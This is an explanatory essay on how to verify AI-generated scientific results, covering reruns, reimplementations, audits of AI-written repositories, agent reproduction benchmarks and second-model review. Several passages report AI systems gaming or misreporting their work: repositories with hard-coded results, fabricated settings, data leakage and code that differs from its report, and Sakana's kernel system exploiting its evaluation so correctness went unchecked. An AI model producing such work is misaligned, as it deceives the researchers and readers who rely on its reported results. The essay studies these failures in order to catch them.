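# Verifying an AI System's Scientific Results: Is Checking the Computation Enough?

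## What an AI system claims, and what a check can show

Verifying an AI system's scientific result means finding out whether the result is true, or at least whether the work behind it is sound. Scientists have long done this for one another by reading papers, repeating calculations and redoing experiments, but there is now more to check. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put 722 mathematics papers online at once, by Constantin's count in *OpenAI maths release* (2026), all produced by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the papers fall into 372 groups and came from about 4,000 problems given to the model. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to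 build scientific understanding* described the company's next manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

Referees cannot read at that rate. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) put the October total at 719. They expect software to do most of the checking, and AI agents to increasingly run that software. How reassuring this is depends on the type of result and on what a check can establish about it.

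### Four kinds of claim

A claim is anything the author or the AI system presents as true, in words, a formula, a table or a figure. Claims differ in what would make them true.

A theorem is true if it follows from the axioms, whatever any experiment finds. The results OpenAI announced in October included one of this kind, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take on certain logic puzzles) is false. A numerical result is a number calculated from stated inputs, such as the highest point of a curve or the load on a bridge in a high wind. It only has to be close enough to the true value, so someone has to say how close.

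An analysis of existing data is less clear-cut, because its result depends on choices as well as arithmetic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used thousands of AI agents to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The choices in such an analysis include which cells to leave out, which comparisons to run, and how to allow for having run so many. The same project also produced a fourth kind of claim, predictions about the physical world, in the form of possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. Finding out whether a gene works that way in a mouse requires experiments on mice.

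That last case lacks the certainty of mathematics. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms from which to derive results, and that quantum mechanics and gravity are not consistent with each other.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the available checks on eight levels, asking whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and whether an AI system could pass it without being right. Formal proof is at the top. Below it are running code against tests, and then physical instruments and simulators. Expert judgment is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. They rank expert judgment below automatic tests because an AI system can mislead an expert but cannot get a proof checker to accept a wrong proof. Even one level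 below formal proof, they note, a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism, so passing the check no longer guarantees that the claim is true.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe every check, whatever the field, in terms of three objects. The claim is the author's statement. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted", "p < 0.05" or "converged".

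There is a gap on either side of the artefact. The gap between artefact and verdict depends on whether the tool correctly processed what it received. A good tool closes this gap. For example, a proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules, so when it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Eigner and colleagues want grounds for relying on a tool in this way, including documentation of what its outputs mean, a record of validation, and full output with the warnings left in.

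Fidelity is whether the artefact that ran matches the claim the author wrote. No tool settles this, because a tool receives only the artefact. The problem is more serious with AI-produced work than it used to be, since the AI system usually writes the artefact too and makes small decisions along the way that nobody reviews.

| Kind of claim | Typical artefact | What the verdict establishes | What it leaves open |
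|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Formal statement and proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's theorem |
| Numerical result | Symbolic or numerical computation | A value, exact or within a stated tolerance | Cases near the tolerance; mistakes in setting up the problem |
| Analysis of existing data | Statistical script | Estimates and tests for the data and model in the script | Whether the author described that data, that model and that test |
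| Prediction about the physical world | Simulation | A solution of the simulated equations | Whether the equations match the author's description, and whether the description matches nature |

An invented example makes the two gaps easier to see. An AI system analyses a trial of a blood-pressure drug and writes: "In patients who received the drug, systolic pressure fell by 12 points on average." A hundred patients received it. Sixty took the full course, and their pressure fell by 12 points on average. Forty stopped early but still came in for the final measurement, and theirs fell by 2. The average over everyone who received the drug is therefore

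(60 × 12 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 8.

One line of the script keeps only the patients who finished the course. The script then adds up their readings, divides the total by sixty, and prints 12.

Every check on the artefact will now succeed. The script runs without a warning, the division is right, and anyone who reruns it gets 12, so there is no longer a gap between artefact and verdict. But the claim is still wrong, by four points out of eight. Eigner and colleagues describe the verdict in such a case as "still correct, but about something else".

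The author can fix this by either deleting the line from the script or changing the sentence to "in patients who completed the course". Both changes would make the artefact match the claim, and the computation gives no reason to prefer one, but a doctor who wants to know what will happen if she prescribes the drug probably wants the 8.

One test that Eigner and colleagues propose would at least signal a problem. They change a single item and run the check again. If the result stays the same when the item should matter, the artefact never used it. The script still prints 12 when the reading of one patient who stopped early is changed from 2 to 50. But someone first has to know that this patient should count. For statistical work, Eigner and colleagues treat the population as part of the claim, along with the test, the error rate and any correction for multiple comparisons.

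Such mismatches occur in practice. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI across the research process, describes generated code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm, and considers this kind of failure a major source of error. Eigner and colleagues recount an earlier, simpler example from software engineering. When researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the programs previously counted as correct failed.

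Sometimes the claim itself is ambiguous. Eigner and colleagues gave their mathematical checking system the statement that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* at or above zero, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788. The system tested two readings in Lean, disproving the one in which 0.37 means exactly 37/100 and proving the one in which it is rounded to two decimals. Only a person who knows what the author meant can say which verdict applies, which is one reason Eigner and colleagues build fixed points for human decisions into their procedure.

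A faithful artefact is not enough to establish a prediction about the physical world. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook recalls looking into collision-avoidance software while doing some work for Amazon's drone programme. The software came with a formal guarantee, but it held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity at precisely the same altitude. Cook remarks that if everything flew like that, nobody would need collision avoidance. The mathematics could be flawless and the drones could still hit each other. Eigner and colleagues accept that their own method has the same limit, and that data are needed to settle whether a model describes the real system.

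### Rerun, reimplementation and replication

Different disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different ways, some of them contradictory. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) is still a convenient reference point. It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across several studies of the same question, each of which has collected its own data.

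The direct test of reproducibility is to rerun the published code on the published data and check whether the same numbers come out. Often they should agree to the last digit, but as the National Academies explain, parallel processors can produce slightly different outputs from the same inputs, all equally credible.

In a reimplementation, the checker keeps the data but writes new code from a description of the computation, without using the original program. This falls between the two official definitions, but it deserves its own name because it can expose mistakes that a rerun would repeat. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Creel, describes a case from cosmology that comes close. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, which different people had written in different programming languages.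 The results disagreed at first, and the comparison uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about. Both tools were respected, but a checker can rely on a tool to get from an artefact to a verdict only as far as people have tested that tool.

Eigner and colleagues use the same idea in their system for statistics, which runs each analysis in both Python and the statistical language R and compares the answers number by number. For quantities with an exact formula, it allows a relative difference of one part in a million. They say a match means that the computation is right for those data and that plan, but the plan may still be the wrong one.

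Replication is the only one of these checks that tests the claim again with newly collected data, and its results are the hardest to interpret. The National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failed one does not conclusively refute it.

In the drug trial, the three checks can give different results. A rerun gives 12. A reimplementation gives 8 if the checker works from the sentence in the paper, but 12 if the checker works from a description of the script that includes the filter. A replication needs a hundred new patients. Their average might be near 8, or might not, since patients vary, and either way it would not identify the line in the script that caused the problem.

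### What transparency is for

The National Academies define transparency as the extent to which researchers provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. They also quote an earlier version of this demand, a 1995 paraphrase of Jon Claerbout, a pioneer of reproducible research. It says that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and the full set of instructions that generated the figures.

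Having the code mainly gives readers a chance to catch mistakes. Rerunning code that contains an error will reproduce the error, but a reader who inspects the code may find it. The National Academies mention a case in which an attempt to reproduce earlier economics results revealed errors in a statistics program that many economists were using.

A person can have the material in view and still be unable to judge the claim from it. Creel separates three kinds of knowledge that people often confuse, though a person can have any one without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code produces the result, which takes more than being able to read it. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

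Suppose the AI system in the drug trial had removed the forty patients before it saved the data file, so that the script needed no filter. The code would then be a few correct lines of plain averaging. A reader could understand the algorithm and every line of code without knowing that any patients were missing. To find the error, the reader would have to know where the rows in the file had come from, and enough about drug trials to see that removing those patients was more than routine data cleaning.

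Size is another obstacle to checking. Creel observes that someone could in principle print out each of the thousands of cases in a computer-aided proof and go through them by hand, but for a long enough program this would take more than a lifetime. Creel has skilled readers in mind, and anyone else would run into difficulty much sooner.

AI developers vary a good deal in what they disclose. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs with Lean versions, a paper on the solutions, and a model's reconstruction of how the proofs were developed. Willison (2026) called this "a decent level of transparency" and asked for the prompts. Willison also noted that OpenAI put the cost of each proof at under $2,000 but had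 not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

### The thesis

There is nevertheless a serious case that an open computation is enough. Anyone who has the code, the data and the settings can run a computation again, whereas nobody can repeat an experiment on the same mouse in the same state. In theory, a computation also comes with "a detailed log of every action taken by the computer", as the biostatistician Roger Peng put it in a passage that the National Academies quote, and no laboratory notebook is that complete.

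Cook points out that verifying a solution can take far less computation than finding it, and that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%. Formal mathematics has taken this kind of checking furthest. A project description on Reservoir, the package registry for Lean, calls it the one domain "where you don't have to trust the worker". The project collected 2,349 verified proofs in under two weeks from eight human contributors and an uncounted number of AI agents, and whether Lean accepted a proof did not depend on who contributed it.

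Outside formal mathematics, readers used to be the weak point in checking results, because public code is of little use to people who can't follow it or don't have a week to spend on it. Now anyone can give a capable AI model the paper, code and data, and ask it to rerun the analysis, write a second version from scratch, and look for errors such as a line that drops forty patients, however tedious the work. A model also seems able to check whether a paper's claims match the artefact, since it can read both. *ScientistOne* (2026) already includes such a step, in which a language model judges whether a paper's method section faithfully describes the code. If one person's model misses an error, someone else can try a different model on the same files without asking permission.

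On this view, the author's honesty, employer and reputation don't matter, because a computation is public and repeatable. Anyone with a capable model can check it without having to trust the person or machine that produced it.

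## Publishing the code and inviting readers to rerun it

The simplest check is to rerun the published code. If the numbers match, that rules out some problems, such as the author mistyping a result or making it up. But reruns often fail for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, and sometimes the numbers match even though the claim is false.

### What a rerun involves

Suppose the AI system that analysed the blood-pressure trial has put its work online. To rerun the analysis, a reader needs the code, the data and a computing environment, meaning the programming language, the libraries the code uses and sometimes a particular kind of hardware, all in versions that work together. If the analysis uses random numbers, she also needs the seeds, which are the starting values from which the computer generates them. She then has to run the code and compare her output with the published figure.

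The published files are often incomplete. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check what was released with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A third of the papers came with code, data and any trained model the result depended on. Another 44% lacked the trained model, so a checker would have to train it again, and 13% had no code. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) began with 251 candidate studies and had to drop 61 because the data were missing or private.

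A published file can also have the wrong contents. In one AI-generated repository that Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Text*, the file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page, so the image-generation program crashed. Only the last stage, which scores the images, still ran, and it produced a score of 30.66, compared with 32.24 in the report. Shen and colleagues recorded the attempt as "blocked" because nobody had yet tested the reported score, though a hurried reader might have concluded that it was exaggerated.

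The software environment causes subtler problems. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compares new programs for graphics chips with older ones that another team had timed under earlier versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The paper warns that the newer versions can change how fast the standard routines run. A program that was twice as fast as the standard routine last year may therefore have a smaller lead now, even though its code hasn't changed. Some environments also cost money. Three of the twelve sample tasks released for one recent benchmark need commercial simulation software, so readers without a licence can't run them.

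AI research systems often leave out random seeds. Without them, rerunning a method that involves chance can produce different results each time, so a failed match is hard to interpret. Rerunning the code can also take more computing power than the reader has, and she may not find out until she tries. Salunkhe and colleagues needed the computing requirements for 100 papers and could read them directly from only 20.

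Even when all the code runs, the last digits of a result can change if parallel processors add the numbers in a different order. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order can affect the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The checker therefore has to choose how large a difference to accept.

The right tolerance depends on what the author is claiming. One report in Shen and colleagues' collection stated that twelve rounds of optimisation had raised a detection score from 99.31 to 99.42 out of 100. A checker who allowed a difference of half a point would accept a rerun that printed 99.31, the score from before the optimisation, so her check would not test whether the optimisation had improved the score.

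### An audit of 188 AI-generated repositories

Shen and colleagues wanted to know how often AI-written reports match the code published with them. They took 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, a system in which AI agents search for better machine-learning models. Each repository was supposed to contain a report, the code and the experimental results.

Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the 188 repositories. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model. They call these unverifiable, since missing files don't show that a result is wrong.

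For the other 96, they established the facts largely by hand. Three Claude models independently looked for possible defects, and three of the authors checked each one against the code. They also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. AI agents then reran the experiments in isolated environments, and the authors examined the records of those runs and repeated some of the failed ones themselves.

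Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers. Eight of those 33 did not do what their reports described, which leaves 25 that passed both tests, or 13% of the original 188. In one defective repository, the report attributed a gain in accuracy to feeding the model each person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, but the code used a different technique. The code ran without trouble, so a reader who only ran it would not have noticed the mismatch.

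The authors found at least one mismatch or similar defect in 28 of the 96 repositories. Some had several.

| Defect | What it means | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive implementation discrepancy | The code runs, but its central steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Data or label leakage | Test data or answers influence training or tuning | 7 |
| Fabricated settings | The code ignores the settings in the report or fixes them at other values | 4 |
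| Omitted implementation | A method in the report is absent from the code | 4 |
| Dummy implementation | The code defines a component but never uses it | 1 |
| Hard-coded result | The script contains the reported number instead of calculating it | 1 |
| Fabricated dataset | The code uses synthetic data or a small subset instead of the stated dataset | 0 |
| Other | Missing dependencies, undocumented choices, exposed passwords and the like | 6 |

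Outright fakery was rare. The seven cases of leakage are more worrying for anyone who relies on this check, because a model that had access to the answers will score just as well when the code is rerun.

A successful rerun was also a weak indicator of fidelity. Defects of this kind appeared in 24% of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers and 32% of the 63 that did not. With so few repositories, that difference could easily be chance.

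Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which first compares the report with the code and then runs the experiments. They tested it against Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and Static-Audit, their adaptation of an earlier tool that only reads, without running experiments. All three used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. The counts in the first three columns below are calculated from their published percentages.

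| Auditor | Repositories flagged as defective | Correct flags | Defective repositories missed | Correct on whether the numbers reproduce | Correct on both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 94 | 28 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 9 | 79% | 35% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 5 | 91% | 71% |

Static-Audit missed no defective repositories because it flagged almost every repository. Codex was right in 29% of its warnings, the same as the share of defective repositories overall, so a warning from Codex didn't make a defect any more likely. ReAgent did much better, catching seven of the eight repositories that reproduced their numbers with the wrong code, but 16 of its 39 warnings were false. It was right about whether a repository was defective 78% of the time, compared with 71% for an auditor that approved every repository without reading it.

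Codex also made a mistake that human checkers will recognise. It lacked the computing power for the full experiment behind the 99.42 result, so it ran a simplified version and concluded that nobody could verify the improvement. But ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.

All 188 repositories came from one system, the only one the authors could find that publishes reports and code together on this scale, so the rates may be quite different for other systems. The 96 repositories they could audit may also differ from the 92 they could not. And ReAgent only compares a report with its repository, and the two can agree even when the experiment was badly designed.

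### How well AI agents reproduce results

Most readers who rerun the code will probably have an AI agent do it. Agents do this well when the code is complete and known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the published code of papers already shown to be reproducible.

In their own, stricter test, they chose 100 NeurIPS papers and fixed in advance one result from each that an agent had to recover. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers when the authors had released the code, data and trained model. Without the trained model the best rate was 27%, and without code it was 15%. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

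None of the four models in that test was among the strongest available. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, tested ten agents, including the leading ones, on 93 published results from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Each agent received the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the specialist simulation software, but not the original code, so it had to reimplement the work. Wu and colleagues then deleted everything except the agent's submitted files, reran those in a fresh environment without internet access, and gave credit only for the results of that run. Anyone checking an AI system's work could use the same procedure to catch a script that merely loads saved results.

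GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%), which required a score above 90% on each. On 71 tasks, no agent achieved full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra's average score was still 59%. Across all the agents, average scores were about 62% for building the model and for running it, but only 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. Average scores also varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

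Huang (2026), *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, a Chinese article on the PaperBenchX benchmark, gives a good example of an agent that did nearly everything right but simulated the wrong phone design. GPT-6 Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It copied a crucial dimension from the paper into its parameter file, and its simulations converged, but the structure that the software simulated didn't use that dimension.

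The language model GPT-5.6 Sol graded the criteria that needed interpretation and was also one of the ten contestants, so small differences in score may not mean much. The low success rate is harder to attribute to anything but the agents, because a human expert had completed every task in the same software before any agent tried it.

This makes a failed AI reproduction weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of those (the best rate in Salunkhe and colleagues' test) and none of the unsound ones. It will succeed on about 37 papers and fail on the other 63, of which only 10 are unsound. A failure therefore raises the chance that a given paper is unsound only from 10% to about 16%.

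Holtdirk and colleagues tested agents on social and behavioural science, where the calculations usually need less computing power. An agent received a study's data, the paper and a claim in plain words, such as that one condition increases some outcome, and had to reimplement the analysis. Holtdirk and colleagues compared its results with the original ones using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within them. They counted a match if the agent's *d*, averaged over five runs, was within 0.05 of the original.

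The first version of their paper covered 76 studies. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no usable effect size for seven of them. Its effect size matched the original in 41% of the rest, and it reached the same conclusion in 96%. In the current version, which covers 180 studies, those rates fell to 24% and 80% among the 169 with usable results.

Human analysts reproduced the original results less often than the agents did. For 84 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues compared the agents with human analysts from Multi100, a project in which 507 analysts had reanalysed 100 published studies. The agents recovered 40% of effect sizes and the human analysts 28%. The original conclusion held up in 95% of the agents' analyses and 83% of the humans'. Holtdirk and colleagues do not conclude that the agents were better. The human analysts were free to choose any defensible method, and a short verbal claim leaves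 many choices open, such as whom to include and what to adjust for.

Some misses were plain errors. In nine runs, an agent performed one statistical test and reported its result as if it came from another, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. In social science, 0.8 already counts as large. Holtdirk and colleagues spotted these errors because they had planned to inspect any value above 10. A similar mistake that turned 0.3 into 0.5 would have gone into the average.

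They also tried removing the methods section from the paper, and then giving the agent only the abstract. Neither made much difference. The agents seem to have looked at the claim and the data, picked a plausible analysis, and paid little attention to the paper's stated methods. That may be a decent way to test whether a conclusion survives a change of method, but it is a poor way to check whether a paper describes its own analysis correctly. In the blood-pressure trial, an average fall of 8 points and one of 12 both support the conclusion that the drug lowers blood pressure, so an agent could agree with that conclusion and miss the error.

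### Who accepts the invitation, and at what cost

Computing is now cheap, at least for small studies. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5, so five runs of a study cost at most $25, whereas Multi100 took several years. Machine learning costs more. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed up to 96 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which comes to $192 at the $2 an hour they assumed. But they picked the cheapest experiment that would support each paper's main claim, and repeating a paper's largest experiment could cost far more.

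Expert time is harder to save. The experts who prepared Wu and colleagues' 93 tasks spent more than 1,000 hours on them, or more than ten hours per task. They spent much of that time deciding what would count as a reproduction and making sure the scoring distinguished real successes from plausible failures. A reader who asks an agent to reproduce a new paper has usually done none of this work.

Somebody also has to investigate the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of a 2026 reproduction challenge at ICML, another machine-learning conference, rechecked every claim that a paper was false. That was sensible, given how often agents fail to reproduce sound papers. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that a false alarm harms authors who have little recourse, and that authors might start tailoring papers to pass an automatic check.

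Some journals now reanalyse submissions before publication. Elsewhere, checking depends on people with their own reasons to do it, perhaps because they want to use the result or because it seems too good to be true. A dull result with a plausible number may never be rerun, even if its code is public.

### Two cases in which outsiders looked

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI made a claim that seemed too good to be true. It had built a system, the AI CUDA Engineer, to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was only 1.52 times, but a few operations ran more than fifty times faster. In its publicity, the company went further and promised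 speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

To its credit, Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and testing them exposed a flaw in its evaluation. The report was dated 20 February. By 22 February, according to a copy of the company's post on Scrapbox, Sakana had thanked a reader with the username main_horse for testing the kernels and finding that the system had cheated by exploiting the way the evaluation program used memory. In some cases, the program never checked whether the kernel's answer was correct. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to marking one's own homework. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised a revised paper.

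Rerunning Sakana's evaluation unchanged would probably have reproduced the reported speedups, since the fault was in the evaluation. Readers exposed the error by testing the kernels separately, which they could do because Sakana had published them. The case supports publishing code, but not relying on matching numbers alone to verify a result.

That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out tasks with loopholes. Some loopholes existed because the correct outputs were smaller than the error the test allowed. If the right answer is 0.000004 and the test allows an error of 0.00001, a kernel that just returns zero will pass and run extremely fast.

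The correction also did not clean up the files already in circulation. To compare its own kernels with Sakana's in 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* had to start from the fastest supposedly correct Sakana kernel for each of 59 problems and work downwards, rejecting any that gamed the test. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, guidance on the benchmark that Sakana had used, recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels carefully even after all the automatic checks. It also suggests comparing their speed with the hardware's theoretical limits, which requires no access to the evaluation code.

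Checking a result is much slower when the authors do not publish their computation, as an older case shows. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity in lab-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two biostatisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. The published description was not detailed enough to follow, so they had to work backwards from the data and results to guess what the Duke team had done.

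They called this "forensic bioinformatics". In a 2009 paper in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, they described gene lists that were shifted one row from the measurements, so the original paper named the wrong genes. They also found data in which someone had swapped the labels for tumours that responded to a drug and those that resisted it. A doctor who trusted such an analysis might choose the drug least likely to help.

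By then Duke was already using the predictions in clinical trials. It suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them in early 2010 after a review, and stopped them for good later that year, after a newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data. Working code and correctly labelled data would have saved Baggerly and Coombes much of their investigation. But rerunning the code can fail to reveal swapped labels, just as it fails to reveal the missing patients in the blood-pressure trial, so somebody would still have had to compare the data file with the original records.

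### The climate paper credited to Grok

In 2025 a paper rejecting the scientific consensus on global warming circulated widely online as the first "peer-reviewed" climate research led by AI. According to the paper, Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, "wrote the entire manuscript", with guidance from human co-authors. A blog post promoting the paper drew more than a million views.

The paper discussed in Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a report from the news agency AFP, gave readers some assurance by including the datasets behind its analysis, which is more than many papers do, and by appearing in a journal. Its promoters also relied on the idea that a machine has no stake in the debate. The experts quoted in the report were not persuaded by any of this, but none of them objected to the arithmetic.

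Critics objected to what had gone into the analysis. The paper relied on contested work by Willie Soon, a co-author who had received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, and by the physicist Hermann Harde, the journal's editor-in-chief. Gavin Schmidt, NASA's top climate scientist, called the paper a "retread" of nonsense. The journal had published it within 12 days of submission and did not explain how it was reviewed. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, noted that anyone can say that an AI wrote a paper and that the paper is therefore unbiased.

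The case against the paper does not depend on whether language models can reason. A chatbot that reasons well can still reach a bad conclusion if its users give it only one side's papers and ask leading questions. Mark Neff, an environmental scientist, argued that language models cannot reason and so cannot do research, but that objection is much less convincing now.

Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who tracks scientific malpractice, said the paper had datasets "but no prompts", so nobody could tell how the authors had asked Grok to analyse the data. The authors could have published the prompts, which might have shown how much they steered Grok. But the prompts would not have settled whether Soon's and Harde's papers deserved the weight they got. Schmidt's objection would have been just as strong if a reader had rerun the whole analysis and matched every number.

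## Asking a second AI model to check the first

Rerunning a computation doesn't check the reasoning around it. A second AI model can read that reasoning and might notice a one-sided choice of sources or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Researchers already use models this way on their own drafts and on other people's papers.

### The generate-and-verify procedure

The physicist Steve Hsu describes a simple version in *How useful is AI for research?* (2026). One model produces a piece of research, such as a derivation or a proof outline. A separate instance, which may be the same model in a new session or another company's model, then checks it under instructions to be sceptical. It returns objections, for example that the fourth line has a wrong sign or that a step relies on an unstated assumption. The first model revises its work, and the checker reads the new version. In *AI's First Physics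 Paper*, Kajuri, also a physicist, explains that the loop ends when the models agree, and the user then treats the result as probably good. However, the models can also agree because the checker cannot find a remaining mistake.

The loop can help a great deal on well-posed problems. Hsu cites work by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who used such a loop with several models in 2025 and solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models typically solved one in a single attempt. But Olympiad problems are precisely stated, while a research question can itself be flawed.

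Other tools apply the same idea to finished papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAIReview, which splits a paper into passages and gives them to a model one at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The model returns comments, each with a quotation from the paper and an explanation of the problem. It works without the paper's code or data.

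### Steve Hsu's physics paper

In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper by physicist Steve Hsu whose main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds of checking, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Human referees then reviewed the paper, and one of them prompted one of its test cases, according to the outline for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold.

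The subject is a proposed change to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian (the operator that governs how a system changes) does not depend on the system's state, which makes the theory linear. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored a nonlinear version in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that his version would allow faster-than-light signals. Physicists have kept looking for a version without that defect, and David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed one in 2021.

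Hsu had co-written a paper on the subject in 2014 and was testing whether GPT-5 understood it. When he asked the model to extend the work to relativistic quantum field theory, it suggested an approach that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed decades earlier. The approach cuts spacetime into successive slices, each containing all of space at one "moment". Relativity allows many ways to cut spacetime, and predictions should not depend on which one is used. So if *x* and *y* are two points on a slice, too far apart for light to pass between them, moving the slice forward at *x* and then at *y* must give the same result as moving it in the reverse order.

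Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, turned this into a condition that a nonlinear theory must satisfy:

[H(*x*), N(*y*)] + [N(*x*), H(*y*)] + [N(*x*), N(*y*)] + iħ(δ*y*N(*x*) − δ*x*N(*y*)) = 0

Here H is the ordinary energy density and N is the added part that depends on the state. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of the two operators doesn't matter. The term δ*y*N(*x*) is the change in N at *x* caused by moving the slice forward at *y*. Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. Kaplan and Rajendran's theory failed, as did a version of Weinberg's in which distant points influence one another. Weinberg's local version passed, provided operators at distant points commute.

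Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, noticed that the condition sorted theories by a different property. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he applied the condition to linear theories too.

| What the energy at point *x* involves | Nonlinear? | Local? | Satisfies the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator at *x* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operators at *x* and at other points | No | No | No |
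| An operator at *x* and its average value there (Weinberg's local version) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if distant operators commute |
| An operator at *x* and average values at other points (the other two theories) | Yes | No | No |

The answers in the last column depend on whether a theory is local. Whether it is nonlinear makes no difference, although that was what the paper set out to test.

Oppenheim uses a pair of entangled particles to explain why the third row is the damaging one. Alice and Bob each hold one particle, and their spins always turn out to be opposite. Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is his particle's spin and ⟨Z⟩ is its average value. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the Hamiltonian vanishes. If Alice then measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down. Now ⟨Z⟩ is −1, and his Hamiltonian becomes −λZ at once, however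 far away he is. Gisin and Polchinski had identified this problem, but Hsu's condition leaves out entanglement and measurement, so it doesn't detect it.

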